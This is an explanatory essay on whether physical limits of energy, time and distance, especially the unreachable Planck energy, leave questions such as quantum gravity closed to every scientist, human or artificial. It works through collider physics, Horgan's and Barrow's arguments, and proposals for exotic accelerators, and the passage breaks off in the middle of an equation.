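# Whether limits of energy, time and distance bound what any scientist, human or artificial, can discover

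## The argument and the physics behind it

Fundamental physics studies the basic constituents of matter, the forces between them and the universe as a whole. Some of its open questions appear to need measurements at energies, over times or across distances that no apparatus can reach. Physicists and science writers have disputed since at least the 1990s whether these questions will stay open permanently. The dispute revived in 2026, by which time AI systems were doing a good part of the calculation in theoretical physics, and people wondered whether a faster theorist could make any more progress on them.

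One answer is that theorists' time was never the main shortage. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, found physicists handing their long calculations to AI agents, but added that physics, unlike mathematics, "is bound to the real world through experiment". Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interviews, reports that one of the seven, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, thought the problem was experiment and saw no lack of ideas. The limited test results are consistent with this. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, reported that the best agent solved 98% of their unpublished research problems, but that no autonomous agent had yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

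Farmer (2026) makes the case most plainly in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*. Physicists already have elaborate candidates for a quantum theory of gravity, including string theory, in which particles are tiny vibrating strings, and loop quantum gravity, in which space comes in discrete pieces. They lack the evidence to determine which, if any, is right. An AI could add another candidate, perhaps a better one, but physicists would still lack the evidence to confirm it. A year earlier, *Will LLMs get us the Missing Data for Solving Physics?*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, described the shortage similarly, citing the string theorist Brian Greene's remark that a direct test of strings would take a particle accelerator as big as a galaxy.

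### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Only data of a certain kind can settle a given question about nature.
2. Those data require an energy, a time or a distance that nobody can reach.
3. No reasoning from the data already in hand can do their work.
4. Therefore the question is closed to every scientist, human or artificial.

The conclusion follows from the three premises. None of them depends on how clever the scientist is, so the conclusion applies to machines as well as people.

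The first premise depends on what it means to settle a question. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by twice the amount that a Newtonian estimate gives. In 1919 Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues observed an eclipse to test this prediction. A measurement near the larger value is far more probable under Einstein's theory than under Newton's, and the likelihood ratio is the factor by which it is more probable. If two theories assign the same probability to every result that anyone can obtain, the ratio is 1, and the results cannot help anyone choose between them. So the premise amounts to a claim that rival theories differ only in what they predict about results no one can obtain.

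Engineering and cosmology decide the second premise, and "nobody can reach" may mean several things there, which the grades of limit below keep apart.

In mathematics the third premise would be false. A valid proof settles a mathematical question without any observation, and a proof-checking program such as Lean can verify every step. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, points out that physics has no equivalent, and Farmer explains that this is because a flawless theory can describe a coherent universe other than ours. Some people who worry about missing data hold the premise less strictly. Economist Writing Every Day also reports Greene's suggestion that an advance in mathematics might get more out of the data physicists already have, and concludes that if AI helps with string theory soon, it will probably be through such an advance.

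### Two theories that do not fit together

Physicists count four fundamental forces. Electromagnetism governs light and holds atoms together, the strong force binds atomic nuclei, the weak force causes radioactive decay, and gravity acts on everything. The Standard Model is the tested quantum theory of all known particles and of every force except gravity. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a mathematical form that, according to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists*, fits all the Standard Model's forces but not gravity. Physicists found the last major particle the model predicted, the Higgs boson, in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring 27 kilometres around at the CERN laboratory near Geneva.

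General relativity covers the remaining force, gravity, which it describes as the curvature of space and time. Matter and energy bend space and time, and bodies move along the bends. Besides the starlight prediction, the theory accounts for a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century, which had puzzled astronomers for decades.

Quantum mechanics and general relativity conflict in a simple case that Richard Feynman presented at a conference in 1957. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, meaning it is in two places at once. In general relativity, the particle's gravitational field is the shape of space and time, so a particle in two places would require two spacetimes at once, and the theory allows only one. "Where do you start if you don't even have a time parameter," the theorist Miles Blencowe asks in Scientific American's *Quantum Gravity in the Lab*.

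The obvious repair is to apply quantum rules to spacetime itself. Oppenheim lists some of the problems with converting the quantities in general relativity into quantum ones. The order in which quantities are multiplied matters in the quantum theory but not in the classical one, so the same classical theory yields several inequivalent quantum theories. One of the conditions on the quantum state implies that the state never changes, which leaves no obvious place for time. And nothing guarantees that the finished theory will reduce to general relativity for large objects. A different approach, treating gravity with the methods that work for the other forces, produces infinities. Theorists can absorb these by adding constants whose values only measurement could determine, but each increase in accuracy requires more constants, without end.

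None of this causes problems at everyday energies or at the LHC's. General relativity works there as an effective theory, which is accurate up to some energy and does not depend on the details of what happens far above it. Its quantum corrections have a relative size of roughly (E/E_P)², where E is the energy of the process and E_P is the Planck energy, defined below. For a collision at the LHC that is about 10^-30. This is why two theories that contradict each other can both pass every test so far, and why those tests provide so little evidence about what should replace them.

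"The problem is that we have more than one," the theorist Carlo Rovelli told Scientific American about theories of quantum gravity, making the same point as Karch. But some of what is missing is theory, because these candidates are incomplete. According to Oppenheim, loop quantum gravity has yet to show that it reproduces general relativity at large scales. String theory permits about 10^500 different universes, by a common estimate that Huxiu repeats, with no sign of which is ours.

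Quantum gravity is at the top of most lists of open questions. A second is unification, the question of whether the separate forces are aspects of a single force. Symmetry's *The Planck scale* reports that some theorists expect all four forces to merge near the Planck energy. A third open question is dark matter, the unseen substance whose gravity astronomers detect in galaxies. The theorist John Ellis told CERN Courier that the Standard Model successfully describes all the visible matter in the universe, but that dark matter "must be out there", and that the origin of matter is a further puzzle. Nobody knows how much energy it would take to make a particle of dark matter, so it is a less certain example of the argument than quantum gravity.

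The further back in time, the hotter the universe was and the more energy its particles carried, so recreating a moment closer to the Big Bang takes a more energetic collision. The physicist James Beacham told Gizmodo that the LHC's energies correspond to those of the universe when it was about the size of an apple, and that anything earlier "is a mystery".

### Why small distances need high energies

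A light microscope cannot show details much smaller than the wavelength of light, because a wave passes over them without registering their shape. The same holds for every other probe. In quantum mechanics each particle has a wavelength, and the wavelength shrinks as the momentum grows. For a particle moving at nearly the speed of light, momentum is just energy divided by that speed, so the smallest distance it can resolve is

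length ≈ ħc/E

Here E is the particle's energy, c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the size of quantum effects. A GeV is a billion electronvolts and a TeV is a trillion. A proton at rest has about 0.94 GeV. Since ħc is about 1.97 × 10^-16 GeV metres, the resolution at 1 GeV is about 2 × 10^-16 metres, a few times smaller than a proton.

The LHC collides protons at an energy of 13.6 TeV, or 13,600 GeV, which is the energy available to make new particles. Dividing ħc by this energy gives a distance of 1.4 × 10^-20 metres. But protons are bundles of quarks and gluons, and the relevant collisions are between individual constituents, each carrying only a fraction of its proton's energy. The LHC therefore usually probes distances nearer 10^-19 metres.

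The Planck energy is about 1.2 × 10^19 GeV, and the same division gives the Planck length, 1.6 × 10^-35 metres. This energy is about 9 × 10^14 times that of the LHC. It equals two billion joules, roughly the heat from burning a full tank of petrol, and the difficulty is giving all of it to one particle. According to Symmetry, if a proton were enlarged to the size of the observable universe, the Planck length would grow to the distance from Tokyo to Chicago.

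Max Planck arrived at these units in the late 1890s by combining constants of nature, before either quantum mechanics or general relativity existed. In modern notation the length is √(ħG/c³) and the energy √(ħc⁵/G), where G is Newton's gravitational constant. A rough calculation shows why gravity and quantum mechanics should both matter at these lengths and energies. Examining a region of size L requires an energy of about ħc/L inside it. By general relativity, an energy E squeezed within a radius of 2GE/c⁴ collapses into a black hole. If E is ħc/L, that radius equals L when L is about 1.4 Planck lengths. A probe with enough energy to resolve anything smaller would enclose its target in a black hole, and adding energy would only make the black hole bigger. The calculation uses general relativity at a scale where physicists distrust it, so it shows where the known theories stop being reliable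 but not what replaces them. Physicists therefore usually define the Planck scale as the energies and lengths at which they expect quantum effects of gravity to become strong.

### Three grades of limit

People who call a measurement impossible may have very different obstacles in mind, and the argument's second premise is only as strong as the obstacle it relies on.

A limit in principle follows from known physical law, so if the law is correct, the limit holds whatever resources anyone has. The standard example is the edge of the visible universe. No signal travels faster than light, and light from beyond a certain distance has not had time to reach us, so no telescope can detect anything there. This edge is a horizon, a boundary beyond which signals cannot have reached us, or never will.

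A resource limit is a barrier that physical law allows us to cross, but only with resources far beyond those of any present civilisation. Reaching the Planck energy in a particle accelerator is an example. In 1951, Julian Schwinger calculated how strong an electric field can get before it breaks down by creating pairs of electrons and positrons from empty space. The Debrief calculates that even with a field of that maximum strength, an accelerator would have to be about ten times the size of the Sun to bring a particle to the Planck energy. With the LHC's technology, the ring would have a radius of about 450 light-years. Known physical law does not obviously forbid either machine, but nobody is going to build one.

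Present limits come from a current lack of money, engineering or patience, and they are easy to mistake for more fundamental ones. Isaac Newton considered measuring the gravitational pull between two spheres, which would make it possible to calculate the Earth's mass, but dismissed the idea because "whole mountains will not be sufficient to produce any sensible effect". In 1797 Henry Cavendish made the measurement in a shed in London with balls of lead. The heavier balls weighed nearly 350 pounds each, and the rod carrying the lighter pair moved just over a tenth of an inch. His result gave a mass for the Earth close to the best modern figure.

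Only a limit in principle makes a question unanswerable for every possible scientist. A limit of resources makes it unanswerable for anyone with resources remotely like ours, and a present limit makes it unanswerable for now.

### Horgan and Barrow

The argument predates artificial scientists by thirty years. In 1996 the science journalist John Horgan published *The End of Science*. Hayes (1996), reviewing it for *American Scientist*, summarized its thesis as the claim that future generations can only embellish what is already known. Horgan gave physicists a short version the same year in *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?* He argued that science has already found the main outline of nature, that this outline will last because it is true, and that physical, cognitive, social and economic limits stand in the way of any addition on the same scale. He thought only detail remained, along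 with "ironic science", his name for speculation that provokes discussion but never converges on the truth. His main example was string theory, because probing strings directly would take an accelerator 1,000 light-years around.

Reviewers were entertained but mostly unpersuaded. Labinger, in *Review of "The End of Science"*, discussed the book alongside recent announcements of the end of history and the end of physics, and wondered whether it was all posturing for the millennium. Horgan (1997), in *The End of Science*, a lecture at McGill University, recalled a newspaper critic who loved the book but thought it "totally wrong". The most common objection was that physicists had thought the same a hundred years earlier, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. Horgan replied that this history is a myth, because physicists in the 1890s were still arguing over whether atoms exist. He added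 that a century of rapid discovery is no evidence that discovery goes on forever, since it may have been a fluke of favourable circumstances. This second point is fair, but by the same reasoning a slow stretch doesn't prove that discovery is ending. A decade later, in *The Final Frontier*, Horgan judged the limits more visible than ever.

Horgan's list includes both physical and human limits. He says that evolution shaped human brains for breeding rather than for finding deep truths, and that voters tire of paying for colliders. The 2026 argument drops the part of his case about the brain's limits, which an artificial scientist need not share, and keeps the part about accelerators.

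In *Impossibility*, the cosmologist John Barrow (1998) sorts the limits more carefully, separating those that come from the human mind, from technology and cost, from physical laws such as the finite speed of light, and from logic. Simon's Book Blog (2000) describes the book as almost a response to Horgan. It notes that Barrow passes quickly over the rising price of experiments, which a change of government could alter, and concentrates on barriers built into the theories themselves. The reviewer in Physics World's *Science pushed to the limit*, also a cosmologist, admired the book but doubted the value of trying to identify limits. Cosmology was then producing significant advances every few months, and the reviewer suspected that scientists would discover the limits only "by being as ambitious as possible and seeing what happens".

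## How much energy a machine can give a particle

Physicists have operated 31 colliders since the early 1960s, and the collision energy has risen from about half a GeV to the LHC's 13,600 GeV. *Ultimate Colliders* (Shiltsev, 2023) shows that the record grew roughly tenfold every ten years for several decades. At that pace, colliders would reach the Planck energy, which is 9 × 10^14 times the LHC's, in about 150 years. But growth has slowed. The Tevatron, which ran near Chicago from 1987 to 2011, reached 1,960 GeV. The LHC has increased that by a factor of seven, and nobody is building a more energetic collider.

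### Steering a beam round a ring

Accelerators use electric fields to give charged particles energy and magnetic fields to steer them. In a straight machine, a particle's final energy is the strength of the accelerating field times the machine's length. The best superconducting cavities add about 31.5 million electronvolts per metre and the best copper ones about 100 million, so reaching a trillion electronvolts (1 TeV) takes about 30 kilometres of superconducting cavities or 10 kilometres of copper ones. A ring is cheaper because the particle passes the same short row of cavities thousands of times a second and gains a little energy on each lap.

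The magnets have to hold it on its circle. A magnetic field B pushes a particle of charge e and speed v sideways with a force evB. A particle with momentum p needs a sideways force of pv/ρ to follow a circle of radius ρ. Setting the two equal gives p = eBρ, or in practical units

p (in GeV/c) ≈ 0.3 × B (in tesla) × ρ (in metres)

The LHC's magnets reach 8.3 tesla and bend the beam with a radius of 2,800 metres, which gives each proton about 7,000 GeV. Higher energies require stronger magnets or a bigger ring. Iron magnets can reach at most about 2 tesla, the niobium-titanium wire in the LHC's magnets 8, niobium-tin about 16, and the newer high-temperature superconductors perhaps 20 to 40. Shiltsev estimates that a tunnel 100 kilometres around could hold a collider of 100 TeV with 16-tesla magnets, or 250 TeV with 40-tesla ones.

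Colliders fire two beams at each other because when a moving particle strikes a stationary one, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. Two particles of energy E that meet head-on have a collision energy of 2E, while a particle of energy E that hits one of mass m at rest produces only about √(2Emc²). One of the LHC's 6,800 GeV protons would produce a collision energy of about 113 GeV if it hit a proton at rest.

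### Radiation

A charged particle on a curved path emits light, called synchrotron radiation. For a particle close to the speed of light, the energy lost on each turn is

ΔE = e²γ⁴/(3ε₀ρ)

where γ is the particle's energy divided by its rest energy and ε₀ is the electric constant. The loss therefore grows as the fourth power of the energy and shrinks only in proportion to the radius. It also falls as the fourth power of the particle's mass, and this is why the LHC uses protons. A 7,000 GeV proton in the LHC loses about 7,000 electronvolts per turn, a billionth of its energy. An electron is 1,836 times lighter and at the same energy would have to radiate about ten thousand times what it has. CERN's previous collider, LEP, ran electrons through the same tunnel at about 105 GeV, and they lost some 3% of their energy on every lap.

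A ring is no longer useful once a particle radiates all its energy in one turn. Setting ΔE equal to E shows that the highest energy grows only as the cube root of the radius, so a ring a thousand times larger reaches only ten times the energy. For a bending radius of 10 kilometres, Shiltsev puts the highest collision energy at about 1 TeV for electrons and 25 PeV for protons (a PeV is a thousand TeV). Bai, Shiltsev and Zimmermann had put the proton limit at 10 PeV a year earlier in *Ultimate Limit of Future Colliders*. The formula above gives 22 PeV. Today's proton machines are far below all three proton figures, and other obstacles limit them first.

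### More energy also needs more collisions

Collisions that probe smaller distances have a smaller effective target. A process at energy E typically has a cross-section of about the square of the corresponding wavelength, (ħc/E)², times a factor for the strength of the force. Raising the energy tenfold therefore gives a hundred times fewer events from the same number of crossings. To keep the event rate steady, the luminosity must grow as E².

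The number of events is the cross-section times the luminosity added up over the running time. The LHC's luminosity is about 2 × 10^34 per cm² per second. At that luminosity, a process with a cross-section of 6 × 10^-39 cm² occurs about 1,200 times in a typical year of running, or about 10^7 seconds of beam. Designers raise the luminosity by packing more particles into each bunch, circulating more bunches or squeezing the beams into a smaller spot.

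Shiltsev shows that if the power in the beams is fixed, luminosity falls at least as fast as 1/E. Experiments need it to rise as E², so a machine with ten times the energy and the same power would fall short of the luminosity it needs by a factor of about a thousand. In proton colliders, nearly all the collisions that use up the beams are also uninteresting. At the luminosities physicists want for future machines, these ordinary collisions would destroy the beam in about an hour, or even in minutes, and each crossing of two bunches would fill the detector with the tracks of a thousand simultaneous collisions.

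A designer can trade energy against luminosity to some extent. Bai and colleagues quote a rule for proton colliders that the mass of the heaviest particle a machine can discover is proportional to E^(2/3) L^(1/6), where E is the energy and L is the luminosity. Doubling that mass through luminosity alone takes 64 times as many collisions.

### What money and electricity allow

Shiltsev tried to find the most energetic collider that a society might agree to build. He assumed that it would pay no more than three times the cost of the LHC, or about $30 billion, and would supply no more than 3 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, roughly what a million people use and three times what CERN uses now. He estimated costs with a rule of thumb fitted to past machines. For a ring with high-field magnets, the cost in units of one LHC is about

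0.1 √(tunnel length/10 km) + 6 √(collision energy/1 PeV) + 0.3 √(yearly electricity/1 TWh)

By this rule, a 100 TeV proton ring in a 100-kilometre tunnel, using 3 TWh a year, would cost 2.7 times as much as the LHC. Shiltsev considers the rule accurate to within a factor of two. His limits for each kind of machine follow.

| Type of collider | Highest feasible collision energy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
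| Electron ring | about 0.5 TeV | radiation |
| Proton ring | about 100 TeV (14 TeV between constituents) | size, power and cost |
| Muon ring | about 30 TeV | power, cost and radiation from neutrinos |
| Straight electron machine, with cavities or plasma | 3 to 10 TeV | power and cost |
| Muons accelerated inside crystals | 100 TeV to 1 PeV | very few collisions |

The second number for protons is the energy of a collision between two quarks or gluons, usually a seventh to a tenth of the total. Electrons and muons have no known constituents, so all their energy goes into the collision.

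The plasma machines in the table replace metal cavities with ionised gas, in which a laser or particle pulse creates waves with far stronger electric fields. The difficulty is chaining many short stages together. A 500 TeV machine built from 5 GeV stages would need 100,000 of them, and each would have to pass on more than 99.999% of its particles. Crystals could in theory sustain 1 to 10 trillion volts per metre, enough to fit a 1 PeV machine into about 10 kilometres, but nobody has built one.

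Physicists have considered bigger rings. One proposal would put a ring 1,900 kilometres long in the Gulf of Mexico to reach 500 TeV. Enrico Fermi imagined an accelerator encircling the Earth, which would reach about 3 PeV with cheap magnets. James Beacham and Frank Zimmermann calculated that a ring around the Moon would reach 14 PeV. Its magnets alone would cost 20 to 40 times as much as the LHC, and it would use 20,000 to 50,000 TWh a year, about as much electricity as the whole world generates. The Planck energy is nearly a trillion times higher than even the lunar machine would reach.

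None of Shiltsev's limits is a limit in principle. The cost limit of three LHCs and the electricity limit of 3 TWh are guesses about what voters will tolerate, and a much richer economy, such as one run largely by AI, could spend more. However, his cost rule implies that the extra money would achieve little. Cost grows roughly as the square root of the energy, so ten times the budget buys at most a hundred times the energy, and the rule leaves out the cost of the higher luminosity needed at higher energies.

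### The next collider

CERN plans to follow the LHC with the Future Circular Collider (FCC). On 22 May 2026, CERN's council named an electron version, FCC-ee, as its preferred next machine, with a decision on building it due by 2028 (CERN, 2026). According to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026), the ring would be 90.7 kilometres around and run at four collision energies, chosen to produce Z bosons, pairs of W bosons, Higgs bosons and pairs of top quarks. Making a pair of top quarks, the heaviest known particles, takes about 350 GeV.

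FCC-ee would therefore run at a small fraction of the LHC's energy and aim for precision instead. In 15 years it would make about 6 × 10^12 Z bosons and 2.7 million Higgs bosons under cleaner conditions than a proton collider can offer. Small deviations from the Standard Model's predictions could reveal particles too heavy for the machine to make. CERN could later reach higher energies by putting a proton collider of about 100 TeV in the same tunnel. A panel of accelerator experts estimated that such a collider would cost $30 to 50 billion in 2021 prices and thought that its first results were more than 25 years away.

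Funding is uncertain even for the electron machine. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) put the price at about €16 billion in October and expected difficult negotiations. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, judged the science settled but not the funding, and Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, called construction "far from guaranteed". The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, after construction had begun. That machine would have reached 40 TeV, three times the LHC's energy. CERN began a long shutdown of the LHC in 2026 to fit equipment that will raise the number of collisions about tenfold, and plans to run the improved machine until 2041.

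A muon collider could reach the same energies in a much smaller ring. The muon is a relative of the electron with 207 times its mass, so it radiates about two billion times less on the same path. But it decays after 2.2 millionths of a second on average. Relativity stretches that lifetime in proportion to γ, so a 5 TeV muon survives for about a tenth of a second, long enough for some 3,000 laps of a 10-kilometre ring. Engineers would make the muons by firing protons at a target, and would then have to gather them into a narrow beam, accelerate them and collide them before they decayed.

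The decays also produce neutrinos, which pass through the ground and surface many kilometres away. A few hit rock on the way and produce ionising radiation, in a dose that rises as the cube of the beam energy. Above about 10 TeV, this dose limits where the machine can be built. Shiltsev expects the useful luminosity to peak at about 20 TeV and then decline.

The same expert panel estimated that a 10 TeV muon collider would cost $12 to 18 billion. It expected more than ten years of development before construction could start, and more than 25 years before the machine produced results. In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies recommended that the United States start a development programme and aim to host such a machine around the middle of the century, but no government has committed to one.

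### A ring for the Planck energy

To collide at the Planck energy, two protons would each need half of it, about 6.1 × 10^18 GeV. By the bending formula, a ring with the LHC's 8.3-tesla magnets would then need a radius of 2.5 × 10^18 metres, or about 260 light-years. (The Debrief's figure of 450 light-years is for giving a single particle roughly the full Planck energy.) For two quarks inside the protons to collide at the full Planck energy, the ring would have to be seven to ten times larger.

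The ring would not work, however much anyone spent on it, because the proton would radiate away its energy too quickly. At this energy γ is 6.5 × 10^18, and the radiation formula gives a loss per turn of about 7 × 10^20 times the proton's own energy. This classical formula fails here because a proton cannot emit a photon with more energy than the proton has. Quantum theory reduces the calculated loss by a factor of about 100,000, if we treat the proton as a point. The proton would still lose most of its energy within the first few kilometres of a 1,600-light-year lap.

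Weaker magnets and a gentler curve would reduce the radiation. But to keep the loss per turn below the proton's energy, the ring's radius would have to be about 2 × 10^23 light-years, some four trillion times the radius of the observable universe. The size of the universe therefore rules out, in principle, a ring that accelerates protons to the Planck energy.

Even if the beams reached the Planck energy, they would almost never produce the right collision, because the natural cross-section at that energy is about the square of the Planck length, or 10^-66 cm². One event a year would require a luminosity of about 3 × 10^58 per cm² per second, about 10^24 times the LHC's.

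Lacki (2015), in *SETI at Planck Energy*, calculated how much energy a collider would need to reveal quantum gravity, in order to judge whether telescopes could detect such colliders built by extraterrestrials. Two protons at the Planck energy are about 10^41 times more likely to collide in some ordinary way than to reveal quantum gravity, and each ordinary collision wastes Planck-energy protons. A single useful event would therefore take at least as much energy as converting 70 Suns entirely into radiation. Spread over a million years, that equals the power output of a billion Suns. Neutrinos would waste far less energy because they rarely collide in ordinary ways, and a neutrino collider could work with about a tenth of the mass-energy of the Moon. However, neutrinos have no electric charge, so no one can accelerate them directly.

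### Casher and Nussinov's machines

In 1997 Aharon Casher and Shmuel Nussinov of Tel Aviv University considered every kind of accelerator they could think of, not only rings, and asked whether any could give one elementary particle the Planck energy. They concluded in *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?* that none could.

They first saw a reason to expect success, because relativity sets no upper limit on a particle's energy, and speeds combine so that many modest boosts add up to a huge one. An accelerator that gives a proton a γ of 11 could sit inside a larger accelerator that gives the whole of the smaller one a γ of 11, and so on. Nineteen layers would take the proton past the Planck energy without any layer doing anything extreme. The hard part, as with the tank of petrol, is to concentrate the energy of some 10^30 particles in one.

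Laser light can push a charged particle, but the push weakens as 1/γ² as the particle approaches the speed of light, because the light behind it hardly catches up. A brighter laser helps only until its electric field reaches the maximum that Schwinger calculated. Together, these effects make the particle's energy grow as the cube root of the distance, reaching about 1 GeV after the first centimetre. An electron that a laser pushed across the whole visible universe, about 10^28 cm, would reach only 2 × 10^9 GeV.

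Casher and Nussinov give a maximum energy of 4 × 10^13 GeV for a proton ring as large as the visible universe, but their formula has a numerical factor upside down. The standard expression for radiation loss gives about 2 × 10^14 GeV. The Planck energy is still about 50,000 times higher.

Static electric fields fall short of the Planck energy for a different reason. A field of strength F that fills a region of size R gives a charge e an energy of eFR, so a weaker field can give the same energy over a larger region. But the field also stores energy in proportion to F²R³, and by general relativity a region collapses into a black hole if it holds more energy than a limit proportional to R. The product FR therefore cannot exceed a fixed value, whatever the size of the machine. In units where that value is the Planck energy, e is about 0.3, so the particle gets at most about a third of the Planck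 energy. None of the other methods considered comes as close, and a factor of three is well within the error of such an estimate.

A linear machine avoids both the radiation and most of the stored energy. No field in ordinary solid matter can exceed about 100 million volts per centimetre, because a stronger one pulls the electrons out of atoms. At that limit, a machine would have to be at least 10^20 cm long, or about 100 light-years, to reach the Planck energy. Its pipe would also have to be at least 1,000 kilometres across, with walls about as thick. Otherwise, the proton's electric field, which its motion flattens into a sharp pulse, would create particles in the walls and drain the proton's energy. The pipe would have more than 20,000 times the mass of the Sun.

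Casher and Nussinov thought that aiming was a worse problem than weight. The proton would have to stay on its line to within about 10^-9 cm, less than the width of an atom, or it would radiate too much. The gravity of nearby galaxies would bend its path too far after a tenth of the distance. Nobody could correct the path, because a warning signal travelling at the speed of light would arrive only just before the proton. Even if the signal travelled the full length of the machine, a corrective device would have time to move no more than 10^-18 cm before the proton arrived.

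They regarded these as difficulties in principle. Their estimate of the length is less certain than they suggest, because it assumes ordinary solids. Shiltsev's crystal machines would use electric fields 100 to 1,000 times stronger. They could in theory reach the Planck energy over a distance of roughly a light-year or less, but the aiming problem would remain at that length.

Gravity can also give particles energy. If a laboratory hung on a rope close enough to the edge of a large black hole, an ordinary particle falling in would reach it with more than the Planck energy. But the rope would tear under its own weight. To hold, it would need bonds between atoms with about as much energy as the atoms' own mass, and real chemical bonds have about a hundred-millionth of that. Making the rope thicker towards the top would not help.

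William Unruh suggested a machine in which two black holes circle two larger ones, and a particle shuttles between the smaller pair, gaining energy at each pass as a spacecraft does when it swings round a planet. The particle would reach the required energy after about 54 passes. But any error in its path grows at least tenfold with each pass, so the first pass would need an accuracy of one part in 10^50, which the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics does not allow.

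Black hole evaporation is one known process that reaches the Planck energy. According to Stephen Hawking, black holes get hotter as they slowly evaporate, and the last particles to leave should have about that energy. To evaporate within the present age of the universe, a black hole would need a starting mass of no more than about a billion tonnes, and nobody knows how to make one. Casher and Nussinov calculated that making one by focusing lasers on a point would require photons that already had more than the Planck energy.

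They have a long list of failures but no proof, and they acknowledged that "we do not (yet!) see a single common principle". They conjectured a general rule that the time needed to reach a given γ grows as γ³. For protons, this gives a maximum of about 10^14 GeV within the age of the universe. Waiting longer would not raise this maximum much, because the expansion of the universe weakens the beams.

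### Could someone build one anyway?

Lacki disagrees with their conclusion, pointing out that it assumes no large amount of matter can move at very nearly the speed of light. Casher and Nussinov defended this assumption by calculating that a rocket would need a starting mass of 10^17 Suns to accelerate a 100-kilogram laboratory to a γ of 10, even with light for exhaust. But their equation leaves out the momentum that the rocket loses along with its fuel, and the standard relativistic formula gives two tonnes. Astronomers have also since found strong evidence that gamma-ray bursts, the brightest explosions known, throw out jets of matter with a γ of 100 to 1,000. From our point of view, the energy of a particle accelerated inside such a jet is multiplied by about that factor.

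Lacki considers a Planck-energy particle "technically allowed if extremely difficult", as long as relativity holds at these energies. He also sees ways round the black-hole argument about static fields, such as confining the field to a thin tube. He expects such machines to need so much fine-tuning that they are unlikely to arise in nature, though engineers might be able to build them.

He is probably right that nothing strictly forbids it, but the margin is small. His own estimate of the radiation limit is again about 10^14 GeV, and a jet with a γ of 1,000 would raise that only to 10^17 GeV. Reaching the Planck energy would take a γ of about 100,000, far beyond anything astronomers have observed. One particle with that energy would not be enough, because if it hit a proton at rest, the collision energy would be only about 5 × 10^9 GeV. A physicist would need two such particles, moving in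 opposite directions, and would have to aim them at each other to within about a Planck length.

Hebecker (2013), in *AdS/CFT for Accelerator Physics*, asked whether a perfectly efficient machine could turn the Planck energy, 543 kilowatt-hours of electricity, into a single particle with the Planck mass. In certain theories, a four-dimensional world of strongly interacting particles is mathematically equivalent to a five-dimensional world with gravity, and a particle's height in the fifth dimension corresponds to its energy in the other four. In such a world, a collider would be a tower along the fifth dimension with a lift inside. Physicists would load a light particle at the bottom and unload a heavy one at the top, wasting almost no energy.

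But even there, the tower's material gives way above a certain height. That maximum height shrinks as the forces between the particles get weaker, and in our world they seem to be weak. Hebecker takes this as a hint, not a proof, that a law of nature forbids the perfect collider, just as thermodynamics forbids a perfect heat engine.

He offers a rough rule for ordinary colliders. Nobody can focus a beam much more tightly than the wavelength that corresponds to the mass m of its particles, so at most about m²/M² of the energy ends up in new particles of mass M. For protons and the Planck mass, this fraction is about 10^-38, so putting the 543 kilowatt-hours into a new particle would take roughly the mass-energy of two Suns. That is less than Lacki's 70 Suns but just as unattainable.

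By this rule, a heavy, stable, charged particle would radiate very little, so physicists who found one could use it as the beam in a better collider. If they found a still heavier one with that collider, they could repeat the process. Casher and Nussinov likewise noted that their cosmic ring would reach the Planck energy with a stable particle about a million times heavier than the proton. No one has found any such particle, but the possibility means that the limits on machines depend partly on what remains to be discovered.

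### Beyond the Planck energy

More energy would reveal finer detail up to the Planck energy. In 2001 Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas argued, in *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories*, that this would no longer be true if someone got past it.

The reason is the same collapse that prevents any probe from resolving distances below the Planck length. When two particles with a collision energy far above the Planck energy pass within the collapse radius of each other, general relativity predicts that they will form a black hole, whose horizon hides whatever happens between them at shorter distances. At 100 times the Planck energy, the hidden region has a radius of about 200 Planck lengths.

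Below the Planck energy, interesting events get rarer as the collision energy E rises. Above it, collisions are assumed to form black holes. The target is then the black hole, whose area grows as E², so the events get more common. The black holes then evaporate, and heavier ones are cooler, so a more energetic collision ends in more particles with less energy each. In 2010 Matthew Choptuik and Frans Pretorius supported the assumption with computer simulations of general relativity, in which two compact objects formed a black hole when they collided at sufficiently high speed.

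This barrier would remain even for someone with a perfect accelerator, unlike the ones that stop the machines. It is a limit in principle if general relativity holds for large black holes, as physicists have good reason to think. But it does not prevent observations at the Planck energy itself. The particles from a small evaporating black hole would be excellent evidence about quantum gravity, and much of what theorists want to know concerns energies around this level.

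There may also be nothing to discover beyond the limit. If no possible measurement can distinguish points closer together than a Planck length, perhaps the final theory contains no such points. Casher and Nussinov suggested something similar about energy. Quantum mechanics allows no state in which a particle's position and momentum are both exact, so we aren't missing any facts when we can't measure both exactly. A theory of quantum gravity might likewise leave out energies that no machine can reach, in which case there would be no unanswered questions about them.

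### Whether the Planck energy is the right target

The calculation assumes that the effects of quantum gravity first appear at the Planck energy. In *The Planck Scale isn't the limit physicists think it is*, Jacobs, a philosopher of physics, objects that this is only a rule of thumb. The point at which a theory fails depends on what replaces it, and Jacobs argues that nobody can predict this point precisely without making assumptions about a reality that no one has observed.

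The estimate of (E/E_P)² for the quantum corrections to general relativity leaves out a numerical factor that physicists assume is about one, but no experiment has measured it. In many versions of string theory, strings become noticeable at between a hundredth and a tenth of the Planck energy. That would interest theorists, but it would not help an engineer build a machine to reach such energies.

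A proposal that Nima Arkani-Hamed, Savas Dimopoulos and Gia Dvali made in 1998 goes much further. They supposed that space has n extra dimensions, curled up to a size R, and that only gravity spreads into them. Gravity would then look weak to us because most of it leaks away. In units where ħ and c are 1, the true energy M at which gravity becomes strong is related to the Planck energy by

E_P² ≈ M^(n+2) R^n

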